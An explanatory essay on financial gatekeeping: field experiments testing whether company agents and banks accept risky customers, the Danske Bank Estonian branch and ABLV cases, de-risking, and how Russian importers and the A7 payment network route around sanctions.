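A government can't learn its real coverage by reading its own laws. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the behaviour of 1,639 company agents with the grades the FATF had given their countries. For two of the three relevant standards, the grades explained virtually none of the variation in firms' compliance, and for the third they explained less than 4%. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found a closer match with an index of each country's laws in 2010, which explained 17% of the variation. Ignorance may be part of the reason, since about 70% of the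 company agents in a follow-up survey did not know the international standards.

Supervision can work, however. According to Findley and colleagues, company agents in several countries that regulate them almost always asked for identification. But a customer who can register a company anywhere will avoid those countries.

### Names on a sanctions list

A firm could excuse missing a vague sign of risk, but not accepting a person named in the law. In *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022) asked company agents for either a shell company or help opening a bank account. They used the names of six Russian officials under sanctions, changing only the middle initials. A Google search for any of these names returned a first page full of results about the sanctions. The researchers also sent the same requests under harmless names.

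In 2019–20, in countries that had adopted the sanctions, 4.2% of emails from sanctioned names brought an offer that didn't require proper identification, compared with 4.1% of emails from harmless names. In May 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the figures were 3.3% for sanctioned names and 7.4% for harmless ones. Findley and colleagues conclude that the sanctions had become much more effective although the law had not changed, and they attribute this mainly to the war.

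Comparing sanctioned names with harmless ones is the right way to judge whether firms discriminate, but it makes the sanctions look like a stronger barrier than they were, because most of the new gap comes from the rise in offers to harmless customers. To get one offer, a sanctioned customer would have needed about 24 emails on average before the invasion and about 30 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. In countries without such sanctions, the offer rate for the same names fell further, from 9.6% to 5.3%, but an average of 19 emails would still have been enough. As Findley and colleagues point out, emails are free, and somebody could probably send enough in a day to find several willing firms.

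### A dozen companies and 5,000 banks

A shell company is of limited use without a bank account, and banks face much closer supervision than company agents. Findley, Nielson and Sharman therefore tested how often banks accept customers they should refuse in *Banking bad?* (*American Journal of Political Science*, online 2024, print 2025). Because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, the researchers registered a dozen real companies and told the banks nothing false, though they did not mention that the enquiries were part of a study.

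*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an earlier draft of the study, describes the design. The harmless companies came from Australia and New Zealand. Companies from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles suggested tax evasion, and companies from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh suggested corruption. To suggest terrorist financing, the researchers used a trust and a company in Pakistan that they had not managed to register after two years. Each email gave the company's turnover as more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, and asked for an account that could send and receive international transfers. Some emails added a sentence about the rules or the penalties for breaking them, and others said that the owner would not reveal his identity.

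The researchers wrote three times to each of about 5,000 banks connected to SWIFT, the messaging system for international transfers. They also wrote to about 7,000 company agents that might arrange an account. The banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7%.

The differences between companies had little effect on whether banks replied, offered an account or asked for the owner's identification. The clearest exceptions were the companies that suggested terrorist financing and the emails that demanded secrecy. Both led to more refusals and fewer offers, whether or not the bank asked for identification. Banks seem to have turned some of these customers away instead of checking them more closely. A sixtyfold difference in turnover had no significant effect. The researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and the scholars had expected banks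 to be highly sensitive to risk.

In the 2021 draft, the researchers called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk", but the published conclusion is milder. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for Banking Bad?*, the record that accompanies the published article, calls banks "moderately responsive to risk", though the effects are small, and still reports no response to reward.

### Organisational scripts

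A bank that weighed risk against profit should have considered the owner's background, the company's turnover or both. Findley and colleagues suggest that banks instead follow organisational scripts, which are standard routines that staff apply whatever the details of the case. An employee who receives an enquiry about a corporate account finds the matching template and sends back its list of documents. Many of the replies were visibly generic. On this view, regulators have asked for fine judgements about individual customers from organisations that try to give their junior staff as little discretion as possible.

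Scripts would also explain a weakness in the checks banks did make. It is easy to put "passport copy" on a checklist, but much harder to standardise finding out who really controls a company. In the draft, about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not require them from the actual owner, so a nominee could have satisfied these firms. Nominees are professional stand-ins who may serve as directors of hundreds of companies without knowing what the companies do or who owns them.

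The evidence for scripts is weaker than it first appears. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2020), in *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry*, recorded the theory's predictions in advance. They expected reminders of the rules to make little difference and demands for secrecy to bring more refusals, and both predictions came true. But they also expected banks to refuse more companies from corrupt and offshore countries, and their draft reports no significant increase for either. The draft adds a prediction that company agents would respond more to risk than banks because they are smaller and less bound by routine, but the agents responded even less.

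Some of the results also have a simpler explanation. The person who answers general enquiries may not assess risk, which the bank may leave until it receives a formal application. Turnover is also only one kind of reward. The researchers had hoped to offer banks a bonus for not requiring identity documents, as they had done with company agents, but dropped the idea because it would be illegal in some countries. The finding that banks ignore reward therefore doesn't cover the kind that had worked before. In their summary of the published article, Findley and colleagues say only that the results "may be consistent with" the theory.

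If the theory is right, each bank will tend to be consistently lax or strict, because a template that omits the owner's passport this month will probably omit it next month too. A customer would then gain little by returning to a strict bank with a slightly different story.

### From an email to an open account

All these figures count offers made by email, not accounts opened or companies formed, so the true acceptance rate is probably lower. A company agent sells a simple product for a fee, so most of its offers may lead to a company. A bank is more likely to send the application on to other staff, who may ask for the missing documents or insist on a meeting. If only half of the offers in the first round of Global Shell Games had led to a company, the rate would have been about 4.3% and the average search would have taken 23 approaches instead of 11 or 12.

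The 2020 design would have tested this directly by opening accounts at some of the banks and wiring money between them, but the published study's outcomes are offers. There is some evidence that later checks fail too. Findley and colleagues cite a 2011 survey by Britain's financial regulator, in which a third of the banks did not establish who really owned corporate accounts even when the risk of money laundering was very high. That figure doesn't show how many customers got past the checks, because it is a share of banks.

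Silence is harder to interpret. A firm that doesn't reply may have judged the customer too risky, so Allred and colleagues treat silence as "soft compliance". But the firm may also never answer strangers from abroad, in which case it isn't really a gatekeeper for this customer. Which explanation is right affects the estimate of coverage, though not the number of emails needed. Coverage in the first round was about 91% if every silent company agent was applying the rule, and 78% among the firms that deal with such customers if none was.

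Most of the banks that did not reply seem to have been indifferent. Before the experiment, the researchers sent all the banks a harmless question about their services, and roughly 75% did not answer. In the experiment, 77% of emails went unanswered, so deliberate screening can explain few of the missing replies unless banks also found the harmless question suspicious. The researchers then tried to telephone 95 of the banks that had not replied, and more than three quarters could not be reached.

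For customers who alarm a firm, however, silence can be a way of refusing. In May 2022, company agents in countries with the sanctions ignored 84.5% of test emails from sanctioned names and 68.1% of the others, but sent the sanctioned names only half as many explicit refusals. The lower estimate of coverage therefore suits an ordinary-looking customer who won't show identification, while the higher estimate is closer to the truth for a notorious customer.

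The main finding about banks also doesn't show by itself how many customers they accept. A bank that demanded a certified passport and a personal visit from everybody would be equally strict with the Australian consultancy and the suspicious trust. But because most warning signs made so little difference, the acceptance rate for harmless customers can serve as a rough guide to the rate for risky ones.

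Banks replied to 22.7% of emails, but the share that led them to accept a customer they should refuse must be lower, because the replies include refusals and demands for the owner's identification. A customer can also go through a company agent. In the 2019–20 tests, which combined requests for companies and for bank accounts, Findley and colleagues found that about 6% of emails to company agents, and 19% of the replies, led to an offer without proper identification. A bank that asks everyone for the owner's passport will stop a customer who can't produce an owner just as well as a bank that weighs each risk carefully. But a bank that accepts the representative's passport instead will hardly stop a customer who can hire a nominee.

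## How does one lax bank open the way to the strict ones?

In the earlier example of a payment from Nairobi to Texas, the New York bank relied on checks made in Nairobi. How much a strict bank can do about a lax bank's customers depends on what it can see of them. Suppose a shell company registered in London has an account at a small bank in Tallinn and wants to pay $50,000 to a machinery dealer in Ohio. The company won't say who owns it, so a careful American bank would not open an account for it. Its payment reaches two American banks anyway:

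1. The company instructs the Tallinn bank, which takes $50,000 off the company's balance. This is the only bank in the chain that has the company as a customer and a duty to find out who owns it.
2. The Tallinn bank sends its New York correspondent an instruction, which normally gives the payer, the recipient, the amount and a short description such as "equipment", but not the payer's owner.
3. The New York bank compares the names with sanctions lists, and its software looks for unusual patterns. If nothing stands out, it passes the money on, trusting the Tallinn bank to have checked the company.
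4. The Ohio bank credits the dealer. It knows the dealer well, but it has only a name for the payer and trusts the banks before it.

If the Tallinn bank never asked who owned the company, no later bank has the documents that would reveal the omission. Even the first bank sees only part of the route. The Danish law firm Bruun & Hjejle explains in its *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018) that a bank may know only the parties immediately before and after its customer. If the London company is passing on money for somebody in Moscow, the Tallinn bank may see only the firm that sent the company the money.

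A correspondent bank has to put its questions about a customer to the bank that accepted the customer. New York DFS (2020), the state's financial regulator, gives an example in an order against Deutsche Bank. In 2007 Deutsche Bank asked FBME, a Tanzanian-licensed bank that worked largely through a branch in Cyprus, about one of FBME's corporate customers. FBME replied that it had identified the company's owner but that Cypriot confidentiality law prevented it from giving the name. Deutsche Bank flagged another of the company's transactions three years later and still kept FBME as a client. The US government eventually determined that the owner was a Russian businessman affiliated with a Syrian research facility that developed non-conventional weapons.

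### Banks behind banks

A bank can send dollar payments through New York without having an account there, an arrangement called nested access. If it keeps dollars at a bank in Vienna, and the Vienna bank keeps dollars at a bank in New York, its payments can pass through both. The New York bank may notice the first bank's name in a payment instruction, but it has no contract with that bank and no account to close, so it can only put pressure on the Vienna bank.

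Firms that are not banks can nest in the same way. Some customers of Danske Bank's Estonian branch were unregulated intermediaries that moved money for their own clients in Russia and nearby countries. In October 2013 the branch's managers received a memo about ten of these intermediaries, which were using Russian government bonds to get their clients' money abroad faster and more cheaply than an ordinary bank transfer. According to the memo, the branch did not fully know who the clients were. Bruun & Hjejle found that an earlier draft included a statement that the arrangement could therefore be used for money laundering, and that a manager had the statement removed.

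The earlier calculation of a payment network's power assumed that the network could identify the final customer and decide once whether to allow it. A correspondent bank usually decides only whether to serve another bank. If it does, all of that bank's customers, good and bad, get through unless an individual payment looks suspicious. The argument that one permissive counterparty is enough therefore applies twice, first to the customer looking for a lax bank and then to that bank looking for a correspondent.

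### Ten thousand customers in Tallinn

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, acquired its Estonian business in 2007 by buying the Finnish group Sampo Bank. A separate team in Tallinn served customers who lived or had registered their companies outside Estonia. This non-resident portfolio had between 3,000 and 4,000 customers at any time until the bank began to close it, and about 10,000 in total from 2007 to 2015. They came from 90 countries, most often Russia, the United Kingdom and the British Virgin Islands. They accounted for 2% to 4% of the branch's customers but around 40% of the value of its payments, and in 2013 they produced 99% of its profits before credit losses.

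About €200 billion flowed through these customers' accounts in nine years. Nobody has established how much of it was laundered, though people often quote the full sum as the laundered amount. By September 2018 the investigators had examined about 6,200 customers, starting with those with the most signs of risk, and judged the vast majority suspicious. Bruun & Hjejle expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious too, but gave no estimate, and a suspicious payment may still be legal. Danske's board had hired the firm, which also advised the bank on other matters and did not present its work as fully independent. The 2022 guilty plea supports the firm's account of the failed controls and goes further on the deception of other banks.

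Danske's Estonian branch drew repeated warnings. In 2007 Russia's central bank wrote to Danske about transactions worth billions of roubles a month, in which customers appeared to pay for goods that never crossed a border. According to Eesti Pank's *Exceptional release of cross-border payments made by banks in Estonia*, the Estonian supervisor informed the Danish authorities of problems in five separate years between 2007 and 2014. Danske had planned to move the branch onto the group's computer system, which would have let headquarters monitor its payments directly, but cancelled the move in 2008 as too expensive.

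In December 2013 an employee at Danske's Tallinn branch reported that the branch was knowingly dealing with companies that filed false accounts. Auditors from Copenhagen arrived in February. An employee told three of them that the branch did not identify the companies' real owners because identifying them could cause trouble for clients if the Russian authorities asked for information. An outside consultancy then found 17 critical gaps in the controls. Danske still wound the business down slowly, and the last accounts closed only in early 2016.

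These customers needed dollars, which the branch could not supply on its own. The non-resident customers' transactions through US banks totaled about $160 billion between 2007 and 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske agreed to when it pleaded guilty. The US banks regularly asked the branch about its controls and customers, and Danske admitted that it gave them false answers.

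### The correspondents leave, one at a time

In mid-2013 the branch had two correspondent banks for dollar payments, according to an account published by GlobeNewswire. The Justice Department calls the banks in its case US Bank 1, US Bank 2 and US Bank 3. Insurance Journal's *Deutsche Bank, BofA, JPM Drawn into Danske Money Laundering Probe* (2018) names JPMorgan as the bank that stopped in 2013, and Deutsche Bank and Bank of America as the two that continued for two more years. The dates suggest that JPMorgan is US Bank 1, Deutsche Bank is US Bank 2 and Bank of America is US Bank 3, but prosecutors have not confirmed this.

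US Bank 1 had been uneasy since 2008, when employees at Danske's Tallinn branch told it that, after it asked questions, they advised clients to split their business among two or three companies. This made the clients harder for US Bank 1's monitoring software to notice. US Bank 1 objected, and Danske assured it that it had misunderstood. In early 2012, US Bank 1 told the branch to stop sending payments for a shell company that press reports had linked to money laundering. The branch replied that the company no longer had an account, but the same owner had three other companies at the branch, which continued to do business there.

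By June 2013 US Bank 1 wanted to end its relationship with Danske's branch. Danske's executives looked for a "plan b", and one of them preferred to ask for the account's closure before US Bank 1 could announce it. "Then we need to determine future strategy before the next one drops out!" he wrote. US Bank 1 let the branch close the account voluntarily because it wanted to keep its business with the rest of Danske.

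US Bank 3 opened a dollar account for the branch in October 2013. Danske had told US Bank 3 that it wanted to concentrate its payments among fewer providers, and had not mentioned US Bank 1's concerns. The branch's head of anti-money-laundering controls wrote on the application that the branch had no high-risk customers. In July, an employee at headquarters had warned colleagues that US Bank 3 was not a realistic option, because Danske could not truthfully give the assurances it asked for. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that a manager at US Bank 3 would have considered US Bank 1's concerns important. A shared record of refusals might have stopped the branch here, but it would not include a client that a correspondent had allowed to resign.

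Deutsche Bank could see the risk without a shared record. It rated its clients' risk from one to ten and gave Danske's Estonian branch an eight in 2007, a nine in 2009 and a ten in 2010. In November 2013 one of its compliance directors wrote in a draft memo that there was a "basis for closure" of the account, but he apparently never sent it. At a meeting later that month, he argued for keeping the client and limiting the risk. According to New York DFS, the bank kept the account because the branch mattered to its worldwide relationship with Danske and because the bank believed it could control the risk.

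Deutsche Bank had little means of controlling the branch. Between 2007 and 2015 it cleared 1.64 million transactions for the branch, worth more than $267 billion. This total is larger than the Justice Department's because it covers all of the branch's customers. Deutsche Bank identified 340 of the transactions as suspicious, or about one in 4,800. Many of the others were presumably innocent, but the rate is very low for a branch where investigators later found thousands of suspicious customers.

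A correspondent could learn much more by looking at the customers themselves. In the summer of 2015 the bank that cleared most of the branch's dollars declined to keep doing so for non-residents. Danske gave the bank a list of 30 customers with large dollar payments, and the bank reviewed ten. It considered only one acceptable, was uncomfortable with four, and was uncomfortable with customers that the other five did business with.

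The last willing correspondent kept the channel open for two years. From 2014 to early 2016, about $40 billion more of the non-residents' money passed through the United States. US Bank 3 handled only about $3.8 billion for them from October 2013 until the end, so at least $36 billion went another way, presumably almost all of it through US Bank 2. Losing US Bank 1 had caused the branch some worry and paperwork. Eesti Pank found that Danske's cross-border payments from Estonia kept growing strongly until 2014 and only then fell sharply.

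The second departure went differently. In May 2015 US Bank 3 had asked Danske to stop sending it payments for shell companies, and Danske did nothing about the request for three months. When US Bank 2 stopped, Danske moved all the remaining dollar traffic to US Bank 3 without telling it. In the months before the portfolio closed, that traffic included more than $200 million for non-residents, some of it for suspicious shell companies. Payments were still getting through, but much less money was moving. If the $200 million took three months, it comes to about $70 million a month, compared with around $1.7 billion a month before.

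The loss of US Bank 2 was only one cause of the branch's wind-down. The Estonian supervisor had ordered the branch to change its controls in July 2015, and the branch was already closing accounts. Bruun & Hjejle dates the proper wind-down to the second half of 2015 and links it both to the loss of the correspondent and to pressure from the supervisor. The case is good evidence that one correspondent out of two can sustain a lax bank, but weaker evidence that losing the last one would have caused the wind-down without pressure from a regulator.

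The penalties came much later. Danske agreed in 2022 to forfeit about $2 billion, compared with gross income of DKK 1.5 billion (about €200 million) from non-resident customers over the whole period. Deutsche Bank paid New York $150 million in 2020, in a settlement that also covered FBME and Deutsche Bank's services to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Federal Reserve (2023) again faulted Deutsche Bank's controls over the Estonian relationship. According to Winston & Strawn's *NY DFS Enters Consent Order Requiring Nordea Bank Abp to Pay US$35M*, the Nordic bank Nordea had served both Danske's Estonian branch and ABLV, a Latvian bank that closed much more quickly.

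### How the United States cut off ABLV

ABLV was Latvia's second-largest bank, with assets of roughly $4.6 billion. It rated 90% of its customers high-risk, and most of these were shell companies from places with strict corporate secrecy. Several US banks had closed its accounts, and by 2018 it had none left in the United States. It kept making dollar payments through accounts at other foreign banks. This nested access let ABLV get around the voluntary refusals, even though they covered all of its direct US correspondents.

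The US government had a stronger tool in Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the anti-terrorism law of 2001. It lets the Treasury declare a foreign bank a "primary money laundering concern" and impose up to five special measures. Four require US banks to keep records or report information, and the fifth prohibits or restricts correspondent accounts. The Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, announced such a finding against ABLV on 13 February 2018. Its *Proposal of Special Measure Against ABLV Bank, AS* (2018) accused the bank's management of making money laundering a pillar of the business, bribing Latvian officials and handling transactions for parties connected to North Korea's weapons programme.

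The proposed rule also covered nested access. US banks would have had to warn any foreign bank they believed was serving ABLV that it must not let ABLV use its US account. A foreign bank that ignored the warning could lose that account. So a bank in Vienna with no objection to ABLV would have had to weigh ABLV's fees against its own access to dollars. In this way, US banks' refusal to serve a customer can influence banks that American law doesn't govern directly. Secondary sanctions over trade with Russia work on much the same principle.

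ABLV collapsed before the rule could take effect. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and within a week the Latvian regulator had frozen the bank's payments at the request of the European Central Bank (ECB). On 23 February the ECB determined that ABLV was failing or likely to fail, and three days later its shareholders voted to liquidate it. FinCEN had pointed out that ABLV also held accounts in euros, yen, pounds and other currencies, so a ban on US accounts would not stop it from doing legitimate business in those currencies, but the bank lasted less than two weeks. FinCEN never adopted the rule, and it withdrew the finding and the proposal in 2024.

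Banks inside and outside the United States tend to close a named bank's accounts as soon as FinCEN's proposal appears, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Names Latvian Bank Primary Money Laundering Concern* (2018). Deutsche Bank, for example, had identified 826 suspicious transactions connected with FBME since 2008 but kept serving it. After FinCEN named FBME on 15 July 2014, Deutsche Bank decided within three days to end the relationship.

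The private correspondents had known about the risk for years, but the public finding changed their incentive. After such a finding, no correspondent can justify keeping a client by calling it a valued part of a larger relationship. Each also expects the others to leave, like a player in the laboratory games described earlier who learns that everyone else is about to choose a high number.

A small permissive bank is easier to cut off than an equally permissive branch of an important bank. The law requires the Treasury to consider whether using the tool would disrupt the international payment system, and FinCEN noted that ABLV was not large by international standards. ABLV also depended on foreign depositors who could leave quickly. The Estonian branch belonged to a bank that Denmark treats as essential to its financial system, and two of the branch's correspondents were lenient with it because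 they valued the parent's business.

FinCEN has continued to use such powers. In June 2025, under a newer law aimed at fentanyl trafficking, it ordered US financial institutions to stop exchanging funds with the Mexican banks CIBanco and Intercam and the brokerage Vector. Mexico's regulator took over management of both banks within a day or so, and by October CIBanco was in liquidation. That month FinCEN also completed a section 311 rule against Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that it accused of laundering the proceeds of online scams. The Mexican banks suffered quickly because they relied on dollar payments. Such a ban does less harm to a firm that moves money mainly in cryptocurrency.

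### Dropping the country instead of the customer

A correspondent that fears a penalty can either examine the lax bank's customers one by one or drop the bank. Dropping it is much cheaper, and dropping every bank in a risky region is cheaper still. Bankers call this de-risking, and by early 2014 major Western banks were doing it in the Baltic states. The Baltic Course reported that Rietumu Banka, another Latvian bank, had warned its customers of changes to its correspondents for dollars, euros and other currencies.

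The withdrawal was worldwide. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has found that the number of active correspondent relationships fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018 and kept falling in 2019, though more slowly. The value of cross-border payments rose between 2011 and 2018, even though fewer banks were handling them.

Whether this helps gatekeeping depends on which banks are left. With fewer correspondents, a lax bank has fewer chances to find a willing one, and each remaining correspondent has more power to refuse. But a correspondent can refuse too broadly, because the harm falls largely on people who have no say in the decision. If it closes the account of a bank with 10,000 honest customers and 100 criminals, it loses some fees and avoids a possible fine, while the honest customers lose their access to dollars.

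Somalia shows how much can depend on a few bank accounts. The country had hardly any working banks in the early 2010s, and families relied on money that relatives abroad sent through specialist companies. These companies needed accounts at ordinary banks to move the money. In 2013 Barclays told many such companies in Britain that it would close their accounts. Dahabshiil, the largest Somali one, won a court order that delayed the closure. In the United States, Merchants Bank of California, which had served many of the Somali companies, closed their accounts in February 2015.

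Charities have similar problems because they send money to places at war, often in irregular amounts and to partners with few documents. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, a group that represents them, about two thirds of American charities working abroad reported difficulties with banks, such as delayed transfers, requests for extra documents or closed accounts. The figure includes delays, so it doesn't mean that two thirds had lost access. Small countries are also vulnerable because their few banks may depend on one or two correspondents. In Belize, where trade and tourism depend on the dollar, most banks lost correspondent services in 2015 and 2016.

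### Fewer illicit payments, or less visible ones?

Supporters of these withdrawals can point to a finding by economists at the Bank for International Settlements that correspondents retreated more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit finance, as one would expect if banks were responding to real risk. A country that loses correspondents also has a reason to improve its supervision. And a launderer forced to use a slower, more expensive route will presumably move less money.

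Critics reply that customers with a strong reason to move money will find another way, and that the authorities will then see less of it. The Financial Action Task Force has warned that wholesale de-risking can push transactions into less regulated channels, and this has happened with some remittances. The US Government Accountability Office interviewed companies that sent money to Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia. It reported in 2018 that several of them, including all those serving Somalia, had turned to channels outside the banking system. Some carried cash, which doesn't have to travel with the sender's name. But these companies had a legal business to save, and a criminal with less reason to persist might have given up sooner.

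Nobody can count illicit payments directly, so both sides rely on partial evidence. The Estonian deposit figures are among the more useful because they cover the period just after a large permissive bank closed to non-residents. At the end of 2014, Danske's non-resident portfolio held €1.0 billion, or 40% of all non-resident deposits in Estonian banks, so the national total was about €2.5 billion. A year later the portfolio was almost gone, but the total was still €2.4 billion. Non-resident deposits at other Estonian banks must therefore have grown by about as much as Danske lost.

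Some of this growth may have come from new customers, and Danske moved a small number of its non-residents to other departments. Still, it looks very much like displacement from one bank in Estonia to another. The growth did not last, and by the end of 2017 non-residents' deposits in Estonia had fallen by half, to €1.2 billion. In March 2018 the European Central Bank withdrew the licence of Versobank, a small Estonian bank whose cross-border payments had been conspicuously large for its size. The deposit figures cover only Estonia, so they don't show whether customers gave up moving the money or moved it through another country.

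## What happened when sanctions shut Russian payments out of most banks?

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze much of Russia's foreign reserves, put its largest banks under sanctions and banned the export of many goods to it. In March 2022 the European Union cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT. Russian importers could still pay for goods, but increasingly they needed banks in countries that had not joined the sanctions. The Estonian deposit figures cover only Estonia, so they can't show where refused money went next. The effects of the Russian sanctions are easier to trace, because customs offices in many countries recorded the trade that the payments were for.

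### Merchants and black knights

Third countries have long weakened sanctions by trading with the target. Researchers used to concentrate on "black knights", governments that prop up a sanctioned country for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did with Cuba. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early examined decades of US sanctions and separated this kind of aid from trade by firms seeking profit. He found that sanctions fail more often when such firms do a lot of business with the target. Many of the firms were in countries allied with the United States. Merchants in the United Arab Emirates, for example, supplied Iran for years with goods it couldn't buy directly.

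A black knight helps only those it has a political reason to help, whereas a merchant in Dubai may sell to anybody who pays. Such a merchant's trade is therefore better evidence than a friendly government's aid for premise 3, the claim that some counterparty will always accept the customer. However, Early measures success by whether the target gave way politically, not by whether its payments got through. A country can lose a good deal of trade and still refuse to change its policy.

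Russia belongs to a customs union with Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and goods that have entered one member can travel to another with few checks. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), by the economists Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov, uses product-level trade statistics to look for rerouted goods. It compares Western exports to Russia with Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, before and after the sanctions, and separates sanctioned products from the rest. Exports to the three countries rose most for the products that Russia could no longer buy directly. This suggests rerouting, because there would be no particular reason for sanctioned products to stand out if the neighbours had merely been buying more for themselves. The extra trade was large for the small economies it passed through, but it amounted to only a small fraction of the direct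 trade that Russia had lost.

Later figures for Kyrgyzstan show larger increases. *Kyrgyzstan Sanctions Risks Reshape Business* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) reports that in the first ten months of 2025, the country's imports from the EU of "high-priority" goods, the ones most useful for making weapons, were almost 800% above their pre-war level, and its exports of the same goods to Russia had risen by 1,200%. Kyrgyzstan had traded little of this equipment before the war, so the percentages are better evidence of where the goods were going than of how much Russia received.

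Goods and payments pass through different gatekeepers. A lorry can carry a machine tool from Bishkek to Russia without anybody in Germany noticing, but the German manufacturer wants to be paid first, usually in euros or dollars, and a bank has to send the money. For the first two years of the war, many banks would do this, and American officials had not yet threatened most of them with serious penalties.

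### The threat to foreign banks

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which allowed the US Treasury to punish any foreign bank that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry, even if the bank did not know it was doing so. The Treasury could close the bank's correspondent accounts in the United States or freeze its American assets. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of the military industry to include everyone sanctioned under the main US order on Russia, including the country's two largest banks, Sberbank and VTB.

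These are secondary sanctions, and their effect on a bank depends on what the bank has to lose. Let $F$ be the profit it makes from Russian customers, $D$ the value of its access to dollars, and $q$ the probability that serving those customers costs it that access. The business is worth keeping only if

$$F > qD.$$

Take a big bank with $F$ = $20 million and $D$ = $2 billion. It should drop its Russian customers as soon as $q$ exceeds 1%, which is roughly what a single warning from a Treasury official might convey. A regional bank with the same Russian business, but only $10 million at stake in dollars, should keep them even if it is certain to be caught. The threat therefore works best on banks that are well connected and worst on those that are hardly connected at all. (The amounts are invented, but the difference in scale between a national bank and a provincial one is not.)

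The inequality also suggests that some of the lost service will return. When the big banks leave, their customers need another bank, so the remaining banks can raise their fees. This increases $F$, and some banks that had left or had never considered the business may find it worth the risk.

### Turkey, China and the Emirates

According to Turkey's official statistics, its exports to Russia rose from about $6 billion in 2021 to about $11 billion in 2023. In the first quarter of 2024 they were about a third lower than a year earlier. Over the whole year they fell by about a fifth, to less than $9 billion, which was still well above their level before the war.

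China's exports to Russia recovered faster. Chinese customs recorded $68 billion of them in 2021 and $111 billion in 2023. In March 2024 they were about 16% lower than a year earlier, the first such fall in more than a year, and they fell again in April. By the autumn they were growing again, and they totalled about $115 billion for 2024, up 4% after growth of 47% in 2023. Some slowdown was likely even without the order, because Chinese carmakers had already taken over most of the market that Western ones had abandoned, so the order can't explain all of it.

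The United Arab Emirates is the least clear case of the three. In March 2024 Reuters reported that banks there had suspended several accounts linked to trade in Russian goods, and that Russian oil companies were waiting weeks or months for money from Emirati, Chinese and Turkish banks. But the Emirates' non-oil trade with Russia was about $11 billion in 2023 and slightly more in 2024. Annual totals can hide a temporary drop in the spring, and much of this trade is in gold and other goods that buyers may have been able to pay for in other ways.

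Russia's central bank partly blamed payment problems for a fall of about 8% in imports in the second quarter of 2024. Importers responded by moving from the large Chinese banks to small ones, often in provinces near the border, and by hiring payment agents, firms abroad that settle invoices for importers and take a percentage. Neither solution was permanent. A small bank that became known for accepting Russian money attracted a lot of it and then came to the attention of the US government.

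The order had its largest effect in the first months, and Chinese exports ended the year higher than they began it. But the order still hurt importers, because the banks that left were mostly the large, cheap and reliable ones, and importers had to pay for what replaced them.

### What a detour costs

An importer who uses a detour pays in fees and in time. Suppose that a Russian firm has to send $1 million to a supplier. An agent charges 3%, or $30,000, and the payment takes 60 days to arrive. If the firm has borrowed the money at 21% a year, the Russian central bank's policy rate from October 2024 until June 2025, the wait costs another

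$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.21 \times \frac{60}{365} \approx 34{,}500$$

dollars. The detour adds about 6.5% to the price. If the fee doubles, it adds about 9.5%. An importer of scarce electronics can pass that on to the buyer, while one who sells cheap clothes on a margin of 5% has to stop.

A doubling of commissions is realistic. In July 2025, consultants and lawyers told the Russian news site RBC that Kyrgyz banks had become slower, their commissions on Russian payments had doubled, and some transfers had stopped altogether (The Moscow Times, 2025). Four of the larger banks had restricted or suspended transactions with Russian financial institutions at various times in 2024, even though Russia accounted for more than 90% of Kyrgyzstan's cross-border payments.

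Higher costs deter some payments much more than others. A government that needs missile parts will pay almost anything for them, so a 10% surcharge makes the parts more expensive but doesn't stop the purchase. Sanctions that let through only the most valuable payments have still reduced trade, but the payments they were chiefly meant to stop may be among those that get through.

### A payment network with a state bank behind it

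By late 2024 the Russian state was working on the problem itself, having previously left it to importers and their agents. Promsvyazbank (PSB), a state bank that serves the defence industry, and Ilan Shor, a Moldovan businessman who had fled a fraud conviction at home, created a payments company called A7. PSB and VEB.RF, the state development corporation, were among the seven banks that the EU cut off from SWIFT in March 2022. Meduza's *Abramovich tied to Russian payment platform created to evade sanctions* (2026) summarises an investigation by the Russian outlet Proekt, which reported that VEB.RF gives A7 "support". Proekt's sources called A7 the dominant firm in Russia's market for cross-border payments.

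The state openly approved of A7. RFE/RL's *A7, Company Implicated In Sanctions Evasion, Reportedly Linked To Russian Oligarchs* reports that President Putin attended the opening of the company's Vladivostok branch by video link in September 2025. An importer who hands money to an ordinary payment agent risks the agent disappearing with it, whereas A7 could offer something close to a government guarantee.

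A7 works through what the US Treasury calls sub-agents, companies in third countries that pay foreign suppliers on behalf of clients in Russia. Meduza's report on the US designation of A7 (2026) puts their number in the hundreds. The sub-agents use falsified trade documents to make payments for sanctioned clients look like ordinary commerce, according to The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor's Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026). The foreign bank that sends the money may never learn that the sub-agent works for A7.

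That complicates premise 3. A bank that serves a sub-agent has accepted a customer it should refuse, but it may not be deliberately permissive or especially careless, because it deals with a registered company that has an invoice and a plausible trade. Someone else accepted the real customer earlier in the chain, as with nested access in correspondent banking. A7 needs many institutions, but only a few of them have to know what it is.

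Several leaks have exposed the network's records. In July 2026 the Open Source Centre, a British research group, used thousands of A7 documents to argue that Kyrgyzstan had become a key hub for evading the sanctions, according to Radio Azattyk's *Доклад OSC*. In September the *New York Times* published an investigation of A7's shell companies, false trade papers and cryptocurrency, which Radio Azattyk also summarised. In November the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and Proekt reported on where the money comes from.

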